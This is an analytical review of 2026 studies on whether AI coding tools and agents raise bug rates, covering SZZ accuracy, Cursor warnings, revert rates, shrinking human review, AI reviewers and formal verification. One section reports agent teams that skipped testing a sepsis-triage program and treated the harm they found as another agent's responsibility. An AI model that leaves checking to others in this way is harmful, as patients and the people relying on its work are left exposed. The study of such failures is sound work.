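SZZ errors on this scale can hide a large difference between human and AI bug rates. Suppose people introduce a bug in 100 of every 1,000 changes. At that accuracy, SZZ would flag about 172 changes, 67 of which actually introduced a bug. Now suppose an agent introduces bugs half as often, and SZZ catches the same share of buggy changes and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. It would flag about 144 of the agent's 1,000 changes, so the agent would seem to introduce 16% fewer bugs than people when it introduced 50% fewer.

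### Cursor and the size of the code

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated adoption from the first commit that included a Cursor configuration file. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file and had been growing in a similar way.

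In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, and made 55% more commits. Both gains had disappeared after two months. After adoption, there were 30% more warnings on average from SonarQube, a static-analysis program, and the number stayed high. Cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow, was 42% higher and also stayed high.

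The warnings are a total for the whole project, while the speed figures cover only the work done in each month, so a lasting rise in warnings doesn't mean that developers kept writing worse code. For example, if a project with 100,000 lines and 1,000 warnings adds 30,000 lines of the same quality in a burst, it will have 1,300 warnings, and it will still have them a year later if nobody fixes them.

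A second analysis by He and colleagues held the size of the code constant and found no sign that Cursor raised warnings. The estimate was a fall of 1%, with a 95% interval from 7% fewer warnings to 6% more. In projects with and without Cursor, 10% more code went with about 8% more warnings, so the researchers describe the build-up of warnings as "proportional". Cursor did raise complexity by 9%, even at the same code size.

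The two analyses are not fully consistent. He and colleagues list code size among the factors they adjusted for in the first analysis too, so the 30% should already exclude the effect of growth. That adjustment may have been incomplete. The second analysis may also have missed a slow decline in quality, because it adjusted for each project's warnings in the previous month and so measured only what Cursor added from one month to the next. An extra 3% a month would be within its margin of error and could add up to about 30% over nine months. The evidence favours warnings rising in line with code size, but less firmly than the word "proportional" implies.

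The researchers' model indicates that complex code with many warnings slows later work, but complexity rose far too little to explain why all the extra speed vanished. They think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused the increases.

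Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, and 382 of the Cursor projects showed possible signs of using them too. The results therefore describe the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools people already used, not the effect of using AI compared with using none.

### Coding agents, with and without written instructions

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, who had all worked on the Cursor study, applied its method in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) to projects that began to receive pull requests from coding agents. They separated 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI code editor from 117 that had used one. Across the two groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%.

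In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) returned to the same projects to see whether team practices made a difference. They checked which projects had committed standing instructions for their AI tools, such as coding rules or a description of how the program fits together. Their main comparison is between 182 projects with such instructions and 214 without, all of which had no earlier AI editor.

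| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI editor | +3%* | −6%* | +19%* | +43% |
| No earlier AI editor | +36% | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| No earlier editor, no instructions | +38% | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| No earlier editor, with instructions | +28% | +69% | +14% | +27% |

*Could easily be due to chance.

Extra output is least able to explain the results in projects that already had an AI editor. These projects produced no more code than before, yet their complexity rose by 43%. Their warnings may also have risen, but the interval, from 5% fewer to 49% more, is too wide to tell. However, their complexity was already unusually high two months before the first pull request from an agent, so something else may have caused at least part of the rise. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning".

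The researchers don't say whether warnings rose per line. They adjusted for code size, so in principle the 18% is a rise beyond what code growth would explain. But the same method gave the 30% figure for Cursor, most of which disappeared in the second analysis. Nobody has published a similar second analysis for agents, so we don't know whether most of the 18% would disappear too.

Developers and agents added more code in the projects with written instructions than in those without, but warnings and complexity rose less. The amount of new code therefore can't explain why the projects without instructions did worse. Rules such as "run the style checker before you finish" could plausibly prevent many warnings with little effort.

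The evidence that the instructions themselves helped is weak, though. The gaps between the two groups in warnings and complexity are small enough to be due to chance if we treat the groups as independent, which is only roughly right because they share a comparison group. Teams that write instructions may also review more carefully or use better models. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions, about seven, had any before the month they adopted agents. Some teams may have written theirs because quality was already slipping, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test.

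Even with instructions, complexity rose by 27%, so they are not a complete remedy.

### More fixing, or less of everything else

In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found "no broad deterioration" after projects adopted AI. They searched GitHub for projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI assistants alongside the code. Their main before-and-after comparison covers 608 projects that were already public at the time of the first saved conversation.

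A higher share of bug-fixing commits after AI adoption doesn't necessarily mean more bug fixes. The average share rose from 9.6% to 16.9%, but the average number of commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7. Multiplying these averages gives about 1.8 fixes a month before adoption and 1.3 afterwards. This is a rough estimate, because multiplying averages taken across many projects doesn't give the exact average number of fixes.

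Fixes fell by less than other work. This might mean that each new commit caused more trouble, or that existing code needs repairs whether or not anyone is adding to it. If a team stops building new features and only maintains its program, its share of fixes will eventually be near 100%, even though its earlier code has not become worse.

The other measures changed little. Automatic checks failed 29.1% of the time before adoption and 27.4% afterwards, and the share of commits that changed test files rose from 5.2% to 6.0%. When Fang and colleagues modelled the trend over time, they found no reliable change in any of these measures or in the number of fixes.

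That does not show that quality held steady. The model's best estimate was an immediate 13% rise in fix commits, which could be real or due to chance. The typical project had one active contributor, and the average project had fewer than one issue labelled as a bug, so there were probably few users to report faults. Failed checks are also a poor measure of the errors that the checks missed.

Fang and colleagues had no comparison group of projects without AI, and many young projects slow down anyway. They also didn't count static-analysis warnings, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the increases in warnings, total or per line, that the other studies found.

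### Which commits people undo

Comparing AI and human changes within the same projects avoids some of these problems, because both are made to the same program. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI agents. Developers reverted 1.1% of the commits the study attributed to Claude Code, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. Of two open-source agents, Aider had a lower revert rate than people (0.17% against 0.90%), and OpenHands had a higher one (1.38% against 1.03%).

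Claude Code's commits were also more likely to be bug fixes (55.4%, against 41.8% of people's commits), and bug fixes made up a larger share of all commits after adoption in 18 of the 20 projects the researchers checked. The median rise was 9.9 percentage points. Khosravani and Mockus think the more likely explanation is that developers give Claude Code bugs to fix, though these figures alone could also mean that it introduces bugs that somebody then has to fix.

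Data on another agent, Devin, make their explanation plausible. Fixes made up 27% of Devin's pull requests but 46% of the commits it made directly, counting only those whose messages stated a type of work. The share of fixes can therefore vary with how people use the same agent. These figures don't show who caused the bugs that Claude Code fixed.

The researchers traced bugs with a simplified form of SZZ, which looks at the last commit to the same file rather than the same lines. If agents wrote 30% of a project's commits, one might expect them to have written the last commit before about 30% of human bug fixes. The actual figure was a third of the expected one for Claude Code, 38% of it for OpenHands, and 56% for Aider. In 99% of 357 test cases, the simplified method agreed with ordinary SZZ on whether an agent or a person introduced the bug.

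These ratios leave out any bug that an agent fixed. A developer who finds a fault in Claude Code's work may well ask Claude Code to correct it, which would not count as a human fix. People also tend to return to files they have been working on, so the commit before a human fix is more likely to be human even if agents introduce bugs just as often. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios their weakest evidence, because their data lacked between 15% and 46% of recent commits and the true previous commit was often missing.

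The revert rates are more useful, although they depend on how changes are divided between agents and developers. If developers give agents the easy changes and keep the hard ones, the agents will have a lower revert rate without being any more careful. The human rate could rise after a project adopts AI because people no longer do the easy work that used to lower it.

### Differences between agents

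Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found much higher revert rates than the census of repositories did, for both AI-written and human-written changes. The human rate was 11.5%, about seven times the rate in the census.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
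| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from the human rate by more than chance could easily explain. Combining the agents would hide this. All five agents together had a revert rate of about 7.7%, a third below the human rate, but Codex supplied three-quarters of their pull requests. Without Codex, the other four had a combined rate of about 13%, slightly above the human rate.

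The rates are so high because of how they were measured. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to that file for messages that mentioned a revert. In a busy file, this search could easily pick up reverts of unrelated changes. A pull request can also contain many commits, so it has more chances to go wrong than a single commit. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often developers undo AI work, though they may still help in comparing one author with another.

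Even that comparison needs care, because most of the agent pull requests came from projects outside the human sample. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests. The revert figures cover more than 23,000 agent pull requests, of which at most 9,750 came from those 810 projects. If many of Codex's pull requests went to quieter projects, the files they changed would have had fewer later commits of any kind, including reverts.

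Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. These appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, versus 52 for a human one, so it had more code in which such a pattern could appear.

### Tracing bugs back to their authors

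Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched their groups more closely. They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people from popular Python projects, with equal numbers of each from every project and period. They then used SZZ to identify the pull requests with a commit that later needed a bug fix.

The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. In all four, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period (p = 0.021). Even if agents and people were equally reliable, there would be about an 8% chance of at least one result that extreme in four tests. The effect was also tiny by the researchers' own measure.

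The agents' rate fell noticeably between the second quarter and the third. Better models or more experienced users could explain this, but data collection ended in November 2025, which left people less time to find bugs in the newer changes. Comparing agents with people within the same quarter is fairer, because both groups' changes were about the same age.

Reviewers had already rejected about 23% of the agents' pull requests in these projects, compared with about 15% of people's. Some of those rejections had nothing to do with errors, but the sample may still leave out more bad work by agents than by people. Agents also did a lot of work on documentation, tests and updates to outside software, and changes to documentation usually can't crash a program.

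Unlabelled AI work complicates every comparison of AI-written and human-written changes. Searching for Claude's own account would find only 3.3% of the commits that Khosravani and Mockus could link to Claude Code using all their methods. Developers who use an AI editor often leave no trace of it. Some of the "human" changes in these studies must therefore contain AI code, as in CodeRabbit's comparison. Given this mislabelling and the errors in SZZ, there could be a moderate difference in either direction even where a study finds no clear difference.

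### The seven studies side by side

| Study | Proxy | Direction with AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity | Warnings up 30%, probably mostly in line with code size; complexity up 42%, partly beyond it | The two analyses are hard to reconcile |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Warnings and complexity | Up about 18% and 39% | Some differences began before adoption; no separate per-line result |
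| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | Warnings and complexity | Up in both groups, but less with written instructions | Most instructions came with or after the agents |
| Fang and colleagues | Bug-fix commits and failed checks | Share of fixes up; failed checks about level | No comparison group |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverts, bug-fix commits and simplified SZZ | Fewer reverts for Claude Code and Aider, more for OpenHands; more bug fixing | Agents and people may do different jobs |
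| Kraishan | Reverts | Fewer for Codex, more for Devin, no clear difference for the rest | Counts any revert in the same file |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | SZZ | Level or slightly lower | Most commits that SZZ flags did not cause a bug |

These seven results are not all independent. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reused the projects that Agarwal and colleagues had studied, and three of the studies drew on the same public collection of agents' pull requests. Much of the code dates from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

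The strong reading is true only if AI changes go wrong more often than human ones, and the measures closest to real failures don't show that in general. Measured by reverts and SZZ, agents mostly have error rates at or below the human rate, with Devin and OpenHands as exceptions. The strong reading has more support from the Cursor projects, where complexity rose faster than the amount of code. Complex code can still work correctly, but it is a reason to expect more mistakes when somebody changes it later. These studies didn't follow most projects long enough to show whether that happens.

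The warnings fit better with the view that errors grow in proportion to output. In the Cursor projects, warnings seem to have grown roughly as fast as the code, but for agents the question is unsettled. Comparisons of individual pieces of code also conflict. Mao and colleagues found fewer warnings per line in AI code that developers had kept, while CodeRabbit found more issues per AI pull request.

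By the break-even rule, if Claude Code's lower revert rate applied to all of a team's work, the team could make about 45% more commits without having more reverts. The engineers at Microsoft who merged 24% more pull requests would be within that limit. The GitHub developers who used all three kinds of AI tool, and made 2.8 times as many commits, would have almost twice as many reverts as before, which fits the weak reading of the claim that AI multiplies errors.

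## Whether review and testing keep up with the added work

Developers revert only the mistakes somebody notices, so a low revert rate doesn't show that a team is still checking its work. To find out whether d, the share of errors caught before release, has changed, researchers have to study review and testing directly.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of changes in how work is checked. The study covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Three of the researchers had also worked on the Cursor study. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged.

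### A company that ordered twice the output

The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

AI was not necessarily responsible for all of that, since the target also put pressure on everyone. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers used a difference-in-differences design to compare each one's change in output with that of colleagues who had the same target but were not using AI. Their main sample had 564 developers, 113 of whom never used the tools, according to the tools' logs. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

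| Measure | Rise in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change, early 2025 to April 2026 | 109% |
| Effect at April 2026 levels of AI use | 72% |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month (preferred) | 46% |
| Average effect after adoption | 42% |
| The same, adjusted for each calendar month | 22% |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted AI (two methods) | 14% and 18% |

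The effects at April 2026 levels are larger than the averages because the gain grew as developers used AI more. Starting to use AI raised output by only about 12%. The rest of the preferred estimate comes from accumulated use. He and colleagues treat that part as an association, because productive developers also tend to use AI more.

The two methods in the last row fix a known flaw in simpler designs, which can compare late adopters with early adopters whose output is still rising. Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But both methods may understate the effect of AI, because they treat the steep rise in nearly everyone's output in early 2026 as a general time trend. The evidence that AI raised output is stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

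To keep total errors from rising, errors per pull request must fall by 32% if output rises 46%, and by 52% if output rises 109%. Reviewers face the 109% increase because they have to check every pull request, whatever caused it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the average developer changed 2.4 times as many lines a month, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Reviewers therefore had more to read than the number of pull requests suggests.

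### What happened to human review

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Pull requests per developer grew 2.09-fold, which implies that the number of active authors also grew about 1.5-fold. The load on reviewers therefore rose because each author submitted about twice as many pull requests, not because the company added authors faster than reviewers.

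The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews that included a written comment, counted separately from approvals without one, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. The table applies these shares to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| Type of checking | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
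|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 | 3.1-fold |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 | 1.7-fold |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 | 2.9-fold |
| No human review | 11 | 99 | 9-fold |
| Automated review (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 | 14-fold |

The ninefold growth in pull requests that no other person reviewed is correct only if the 89% human review rate comes from January to April 2025, the baseline period for volume. The paper's text gives no date for that rate. If human review had already fallen to 80% by then, the growth would be about fivefold, still much faster than the growth in output.

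In total, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved silently roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading of a correct change, but it does not catch an error unless the reviewer raised the problem elsewhere, such as in a chat.

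Reviewers didn't get faster either. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the rise in volume, 114 hours at the peak and 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall waiting times came down in 2026 because more pull requests went through without such a comment, some through AI review and automatic approval. Automating review is one way to relieve the bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues described, but it keeps errors out only if the automated reviewers are good enough at catching them.

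Changes written without AI also received less human attention. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI work were as likely as others to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took 20% longer from first review to merge, so reviewers apparently did not trust them more. By the end, though, AI wrote about 90% of all pull requests.

The company is an extreme case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference across 2,135 open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, a share that had barely changed since early 2024. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which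 suggests that a few very active people accounted for it.

Developers who run fleets of agents were the exception, as humans reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests. But the rate for these developers was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents existed, so agents account for at most part of the gap between them and everyone else. Faros has also reported that its customers are merging more code without any review.

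### Reverts rose, but more slowly than output

If d had collapsed at the company, reverts should have risen sharply. At April 2026 levels of AI use, the average developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many revert pull requests. The revert rate therefore fell by about a fifth, but it would have had to fall by 44% to keep the number of reverts level. These results fit the weak reading of the claim that AI multiplies errors and contradict the strong one.

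The estimate for reverts is less certain than the one for output. After the researchers adjusted for each calendar month, the estimated increase in reverts from starting to use AI was only about 6%, which could easily be due to chance. Each revert is also attributed to the developer who undid the change, who may have been correcting a colleague's work.

He and colleagues warn that a growing volume of work artificially lowers the revert rate, partly because reverts lag behind the changes they undo. The company's output grew by between 8% and 9% a month, so if developers take a month to revert a bad change, each month's reverts come from the previous month's smaller output, and the rate looks about 8% too low. That would explain part of the fall. They also note that reverts don't capture outages, unnoticed defects, or code that has become harder to maintain. They interpret their results as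 evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is a narrower claim than saying that quality held steady.

Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than output, which is less reassuring. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether developers were fixing new mistakes or old ones. Part of the rise may come from how AI tools write titles. The researchers sorted pull requests by title, and they could classify 78% of the AI-labelled ones but only 63% of the rest.

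The study looked for new mistakes by tracking what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. They were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix after AI-labelled work than after other work, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, and there was no clear excess of bug fixes. The test would miss any fault that a colleague fixed or that took more than a week to appear.

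### Faster decisions, with bugs left uncounted

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) addresses whether automated review can replace the lost human checking. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. Each project went through three periods, first with no generative AI reviewers, then with language models that only commented on the code, and finally with agents that could look through the project and run tools.

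The researchers grouped the projects by how they adopted AI review. In projects that adopted it gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per 1,000 lines of code to 6.0. In those that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. A third group, which had adopted the earlier language models early and heavily, had no significant change.

Dividing decision time by lines of code could exaggerate the gain. If AI tools double the length of a pull request and the team takes the same number of days to decide on it, the time per 1,000 lines halves. In the study, people used agents more for reviewing large changes, so some of the apparent speed may come from the size of the changes.

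Review quality did not improve, though Zhong and colleagues measured it indirectly, through six "review smells". These are habits that might make a review less effective, such as leaving a pull request open for more than two days or changing more than 500 lines at once. Between 78% and 94% of pull requests with AI reviewers had at least one smell, depending on the group and how people and AI worked together, compared with 69% to 76% of those that only people reviewed.

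Most of that difference comes from a smell called "Review Buddies", which applies when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A team that runs the same AI reviewer on everything will meet that definition even if the reviewer catches every bug. Because the study counts an AI as a reviewer, a pull request reviewed only by an AI isn't counted under another smell, "Lack of Review". The study therefore can't show whether d rose or fell.

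It does show how people behave when an agent reviews first. In the two groups where reviews became faster, the agent usually summarised the change, and a person then wrote one short comment. In one example, the person could not reproduce the bug the change was meant to fix, but wrote that the change "looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it. Bainbridge's plant operators could also judge only whether the result looked acceptable.

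### How many bugs an AI reviewer catches

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured something much closer to d. They collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. AI agents then reviewed those pull requests without being told that they contained a bug. An agent got credit if one of its five most serious comments identified the bug.

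The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of these bugs. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had caught 47.7%. The share missed therefore fell from 52.3% to 28.1%, so a team that relied only on such an agent could submit 1.9 times as many changes without letting more of these bugs through.

Half of the bugs were ones that human reviewers had caught before the merge, and the agent found 79.6% of them. The other half had got past the reviewers, and it found 64.2% of those. An agent that replaces human reviewers would thus lose a fifth of what they catch but gain almost two-thirds of what they miss. If people catch a share h of all the bugs that anybody eventually finds, the agent catches:

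**0.796 × h + 0.642 × (1 − h)**

The agent would catch more bugs than human review does if human review catches less than about 76% of them. It probably does catch less than that, because Jones's old figure of 85% for the average American project covered every kind of checking before release, so the agent might do better. Using both would be better still. If people catch 60 bugs in 100, the agent alone would catch 73, and the two together would catch 86, as long as people read as carefully as before.

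The same rates give a rough idea of what could have happened at the company with the doubling target. Suppose its reviewers originally caught 60 of every 100 bugs, and that this number fell in proportion to the share of pull requests they commented on. AI reviewers then check 84% of all pull requests. The table ignores the few automated reviews the company already had and assumes that each pull request contains as many bugs as before.

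| Situation | Caught per 100 bugs | Missed per 100 bugs | Total missed, with 3.1 times the pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | 40 (original volume) |
| After, with AI reviewers as good as the best agent | 72 | 28 | 86 |
| After, with AI reviewers half as good | 52 | 48 | 148 |

With a good AI reviewer, d rises despite the loss of human attention, but the number of missed bugs still more than doubles. With a poor one, d falls and the number of missed bugs almost quadruples. Nobody has measured how good the company's AI reviewers were. All of the company's data predate Claude Opus 5, so its reviewers were probably worse than the best agent in the benchmark.

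The company's code was also private. When Yang and colleagues tested agents on 800 more tasks from the private code of one large firm, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%. Confirming a bug there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The agents may also have seen some of the open-source projects and their later fixes in training, but they could not have seen the private code.

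AI review agents missed more bugs in large pull requests and in those that mixed different kinds of files, so the growth in pull request size probably makes AI review less effective. The agents also relied on misleading descriptions and comments. They spent most of their time reading and seldom ran the program. Even the best agent executed code in only 9.7% of its steps.

The benchmark contains only bugs that somebody eventually found, and it doesn't penalise false alarms. People will learn to ignore a tool that raises five concerns about every change, even if one of the five is often right. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. People also wrote much of the code in the benchmark, which goes back to 2015, whereas in practice an AI reviewer may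 share the author's blind spots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that about nine in ten of the AI-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed came from Copilot itself.

### Agents that leave the checking to others

Reviewing pull requests one at a time can miss faults that appear only when the parts run together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents look for such faults when they share the work. In their main experiment, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent did the whole job or a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all using the same model.

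Each program's score was the share of sepsis cases it caught in a test on 100 patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the agent team's programs scored 59 percentage points lower on average than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models, but 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.1.

Teams of agents were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When teams did discover the problem, they were more likely to treat it as someone else's responsibility. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, averaged over the models. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

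Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, and in some versions they told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety requirements document and making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. Teams organized this way scored about as well as single agents or better.

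The low scores don't all represent mistakes. The agents were also told to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, and the researchers made it impossible to meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so even a perfect program would have spent an average of $1,445 per patient to catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases. Missing many patients was cheaper, and a team might have chosen that balance deliberately. The evidence about testing is more relevant here, because an agent that never runs the finished program can't make that choice knowingly.

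That evidence is limited because an AI model judged from the agents' records whether they had tested the program or noticed the harm, and it had the program's final score when it did so. It had to quote evidence for each positive answer, which limits the bias from seeing the score but does not remove it. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps between teams and single agents were smaller, and testing explained them consistently for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

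Even if a company uses AI for both writing and reviewing, each agent might do its own part properly while nobody runs the whole product. Human teams have the same problem, which is why many make a named person responsible for each release.

### Proofs that no person has to read

In formal verification, a small, trusted program checks every step of a mathematical proof about the code, so the check doesn't depend on a reviewer's attention. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this suits AI well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI can try again. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

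The obstacle used to be that such proofs took years of expert work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. Libraries are collections of code that other programs reuse, so a fault in one can affect many products.

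The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any make it crash. A proof can cover all the possible inputs, of which a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 such tests and to every input smaller than 64 megabytes. They show that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

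According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't have to because the checker does it. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

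A proof sets d to 100% in the formula for escaped errors, for the errors it covers. The term 1 − d is then zero, so more output can't cause more of those errors to escape, as long as the team proves each new version before releasing it. Memory errors are an important group because they include the buffer overflows that Improta and colleagues often found in human-written C code.

The guarantee covers only the ways in which the fuzz tests use a library, so a program that uses it differently could still run into bugs. It also depends on a mathematical model of the computer, in this case one with a RISC-V processor running Linux, and x86 processors are much more common. That limit may be temporary, because a week later Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, announced a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux.

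A more basic limit is that a program can do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls these errors logic bugs, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules of how the software should work. A shop's website that charges the wrong customer and a program that is open to command injection can both finish normally, so a proof that they never crash would not rule out either error.

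Proofs can cover such errors if somebody first writes down what the program should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard, but few programs have a standard that precise. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their point follows from how proofs work. If a team misunderstands what its customers want and writes the specification to match, the checker will accept a proof that the program does the wrong thing.

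Finding more errors also helps only if somebody fixes them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had used its models to find 5,087 security vulnerabilities that it reported to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects. It knew of patches for only 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12%. Some maintainers presumably had little time to respond, and Anthropic may not know about every patch. People had reviewed the reports before sending them, so much of the remaining work was writing, testing and releasing the fixes.

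## Bugs and outages in production after AI adoption

Companies rarely publish complete incident records, so outsiders have little direct evidence of how often software has failed users since AI adoption. Faros can see many of these records because its customers connect their engineering systems to its software. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years, ending in March 2026. The report concludes that AI has raised output and made production systems less reliable.

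For each team, Faros calculated how much each measure changed between the two quarters with the lowest AI use and the two with the highest.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
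| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

### The bug figures

The bug figures are roughly consistent with one another. If each developer merges 16.2% more pull requests and each pull request has 28.7% more bugs, bugs per developer should rise by about 50%, close to the 54% that Faros found.

Taken at face value, Faros' newer figures support the strong reading and reverse its 2025 results, which implied that bugs per pull request had fallen by about 45%. But the two editions studied different sets of companies, and Faros warns against reading precise year-to-year trends into them. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* nevertheless compares the two years and describes the increase in bugs per developer, which was 9% in the first edition and 54% in the second, as "accelerating".

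The strong reading also depends on counting bugs per pull request. Pull requests were 51.3% larger, so bugs per line of code fell by about 15%. Developers also completed 66.2% more "epics", large features that take several weeks or more, so bugs per completed epic fell by about 7%. Bugs per epic could be the fairest measure if epics stayed the same size, since it compares bugs with finished work. If teams started calling smaller jobs epics, the measure would make AI's effect look better than it was.

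Faros did not adjust for the size of changes. It says it plans to test in a later edition whether larger pull requests account for most of the decline in quality.

### The incident figures

The two incident figures are much harder to believe. As noted earlier, they are consistent only if the number of pull requests fell to about 46% of its earlier level. But merges per developer rose by 16.2%, so all three figures could describe the same teams only if those teams had lost about 60% of their developers.

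Each figure could come from a different group of customers, because Faros reported any measure for which it had data from at least six companies. The figures could also depend on the method of averaging. Suppose a large team goes from 10 incidents in 1,000 pull requests to 12 in 1,200, and a small team goes from one incident in 20 pull requests to three in 10. The large team's incident rate has not changed, while the small team's has risen by 500%, so the average increase is 250%. But if we pool the two teams' work, the rate has risen by only 15%.

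Faros reports its incident figures inconsistently. In places it says that incidents have tripled, but its own monthly count contradicts this. It also says that the probability of an incident per pull request has more than tripled, but *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, a web version of the findings, explains that the figure is "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents.

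The monthly count is the safer figure. If the number of developers stayed the same and merges rose by 16.2%, a 57.9% rise in monthly incidents would mean about 36% more incidents per pull request, far less than 242.7%.

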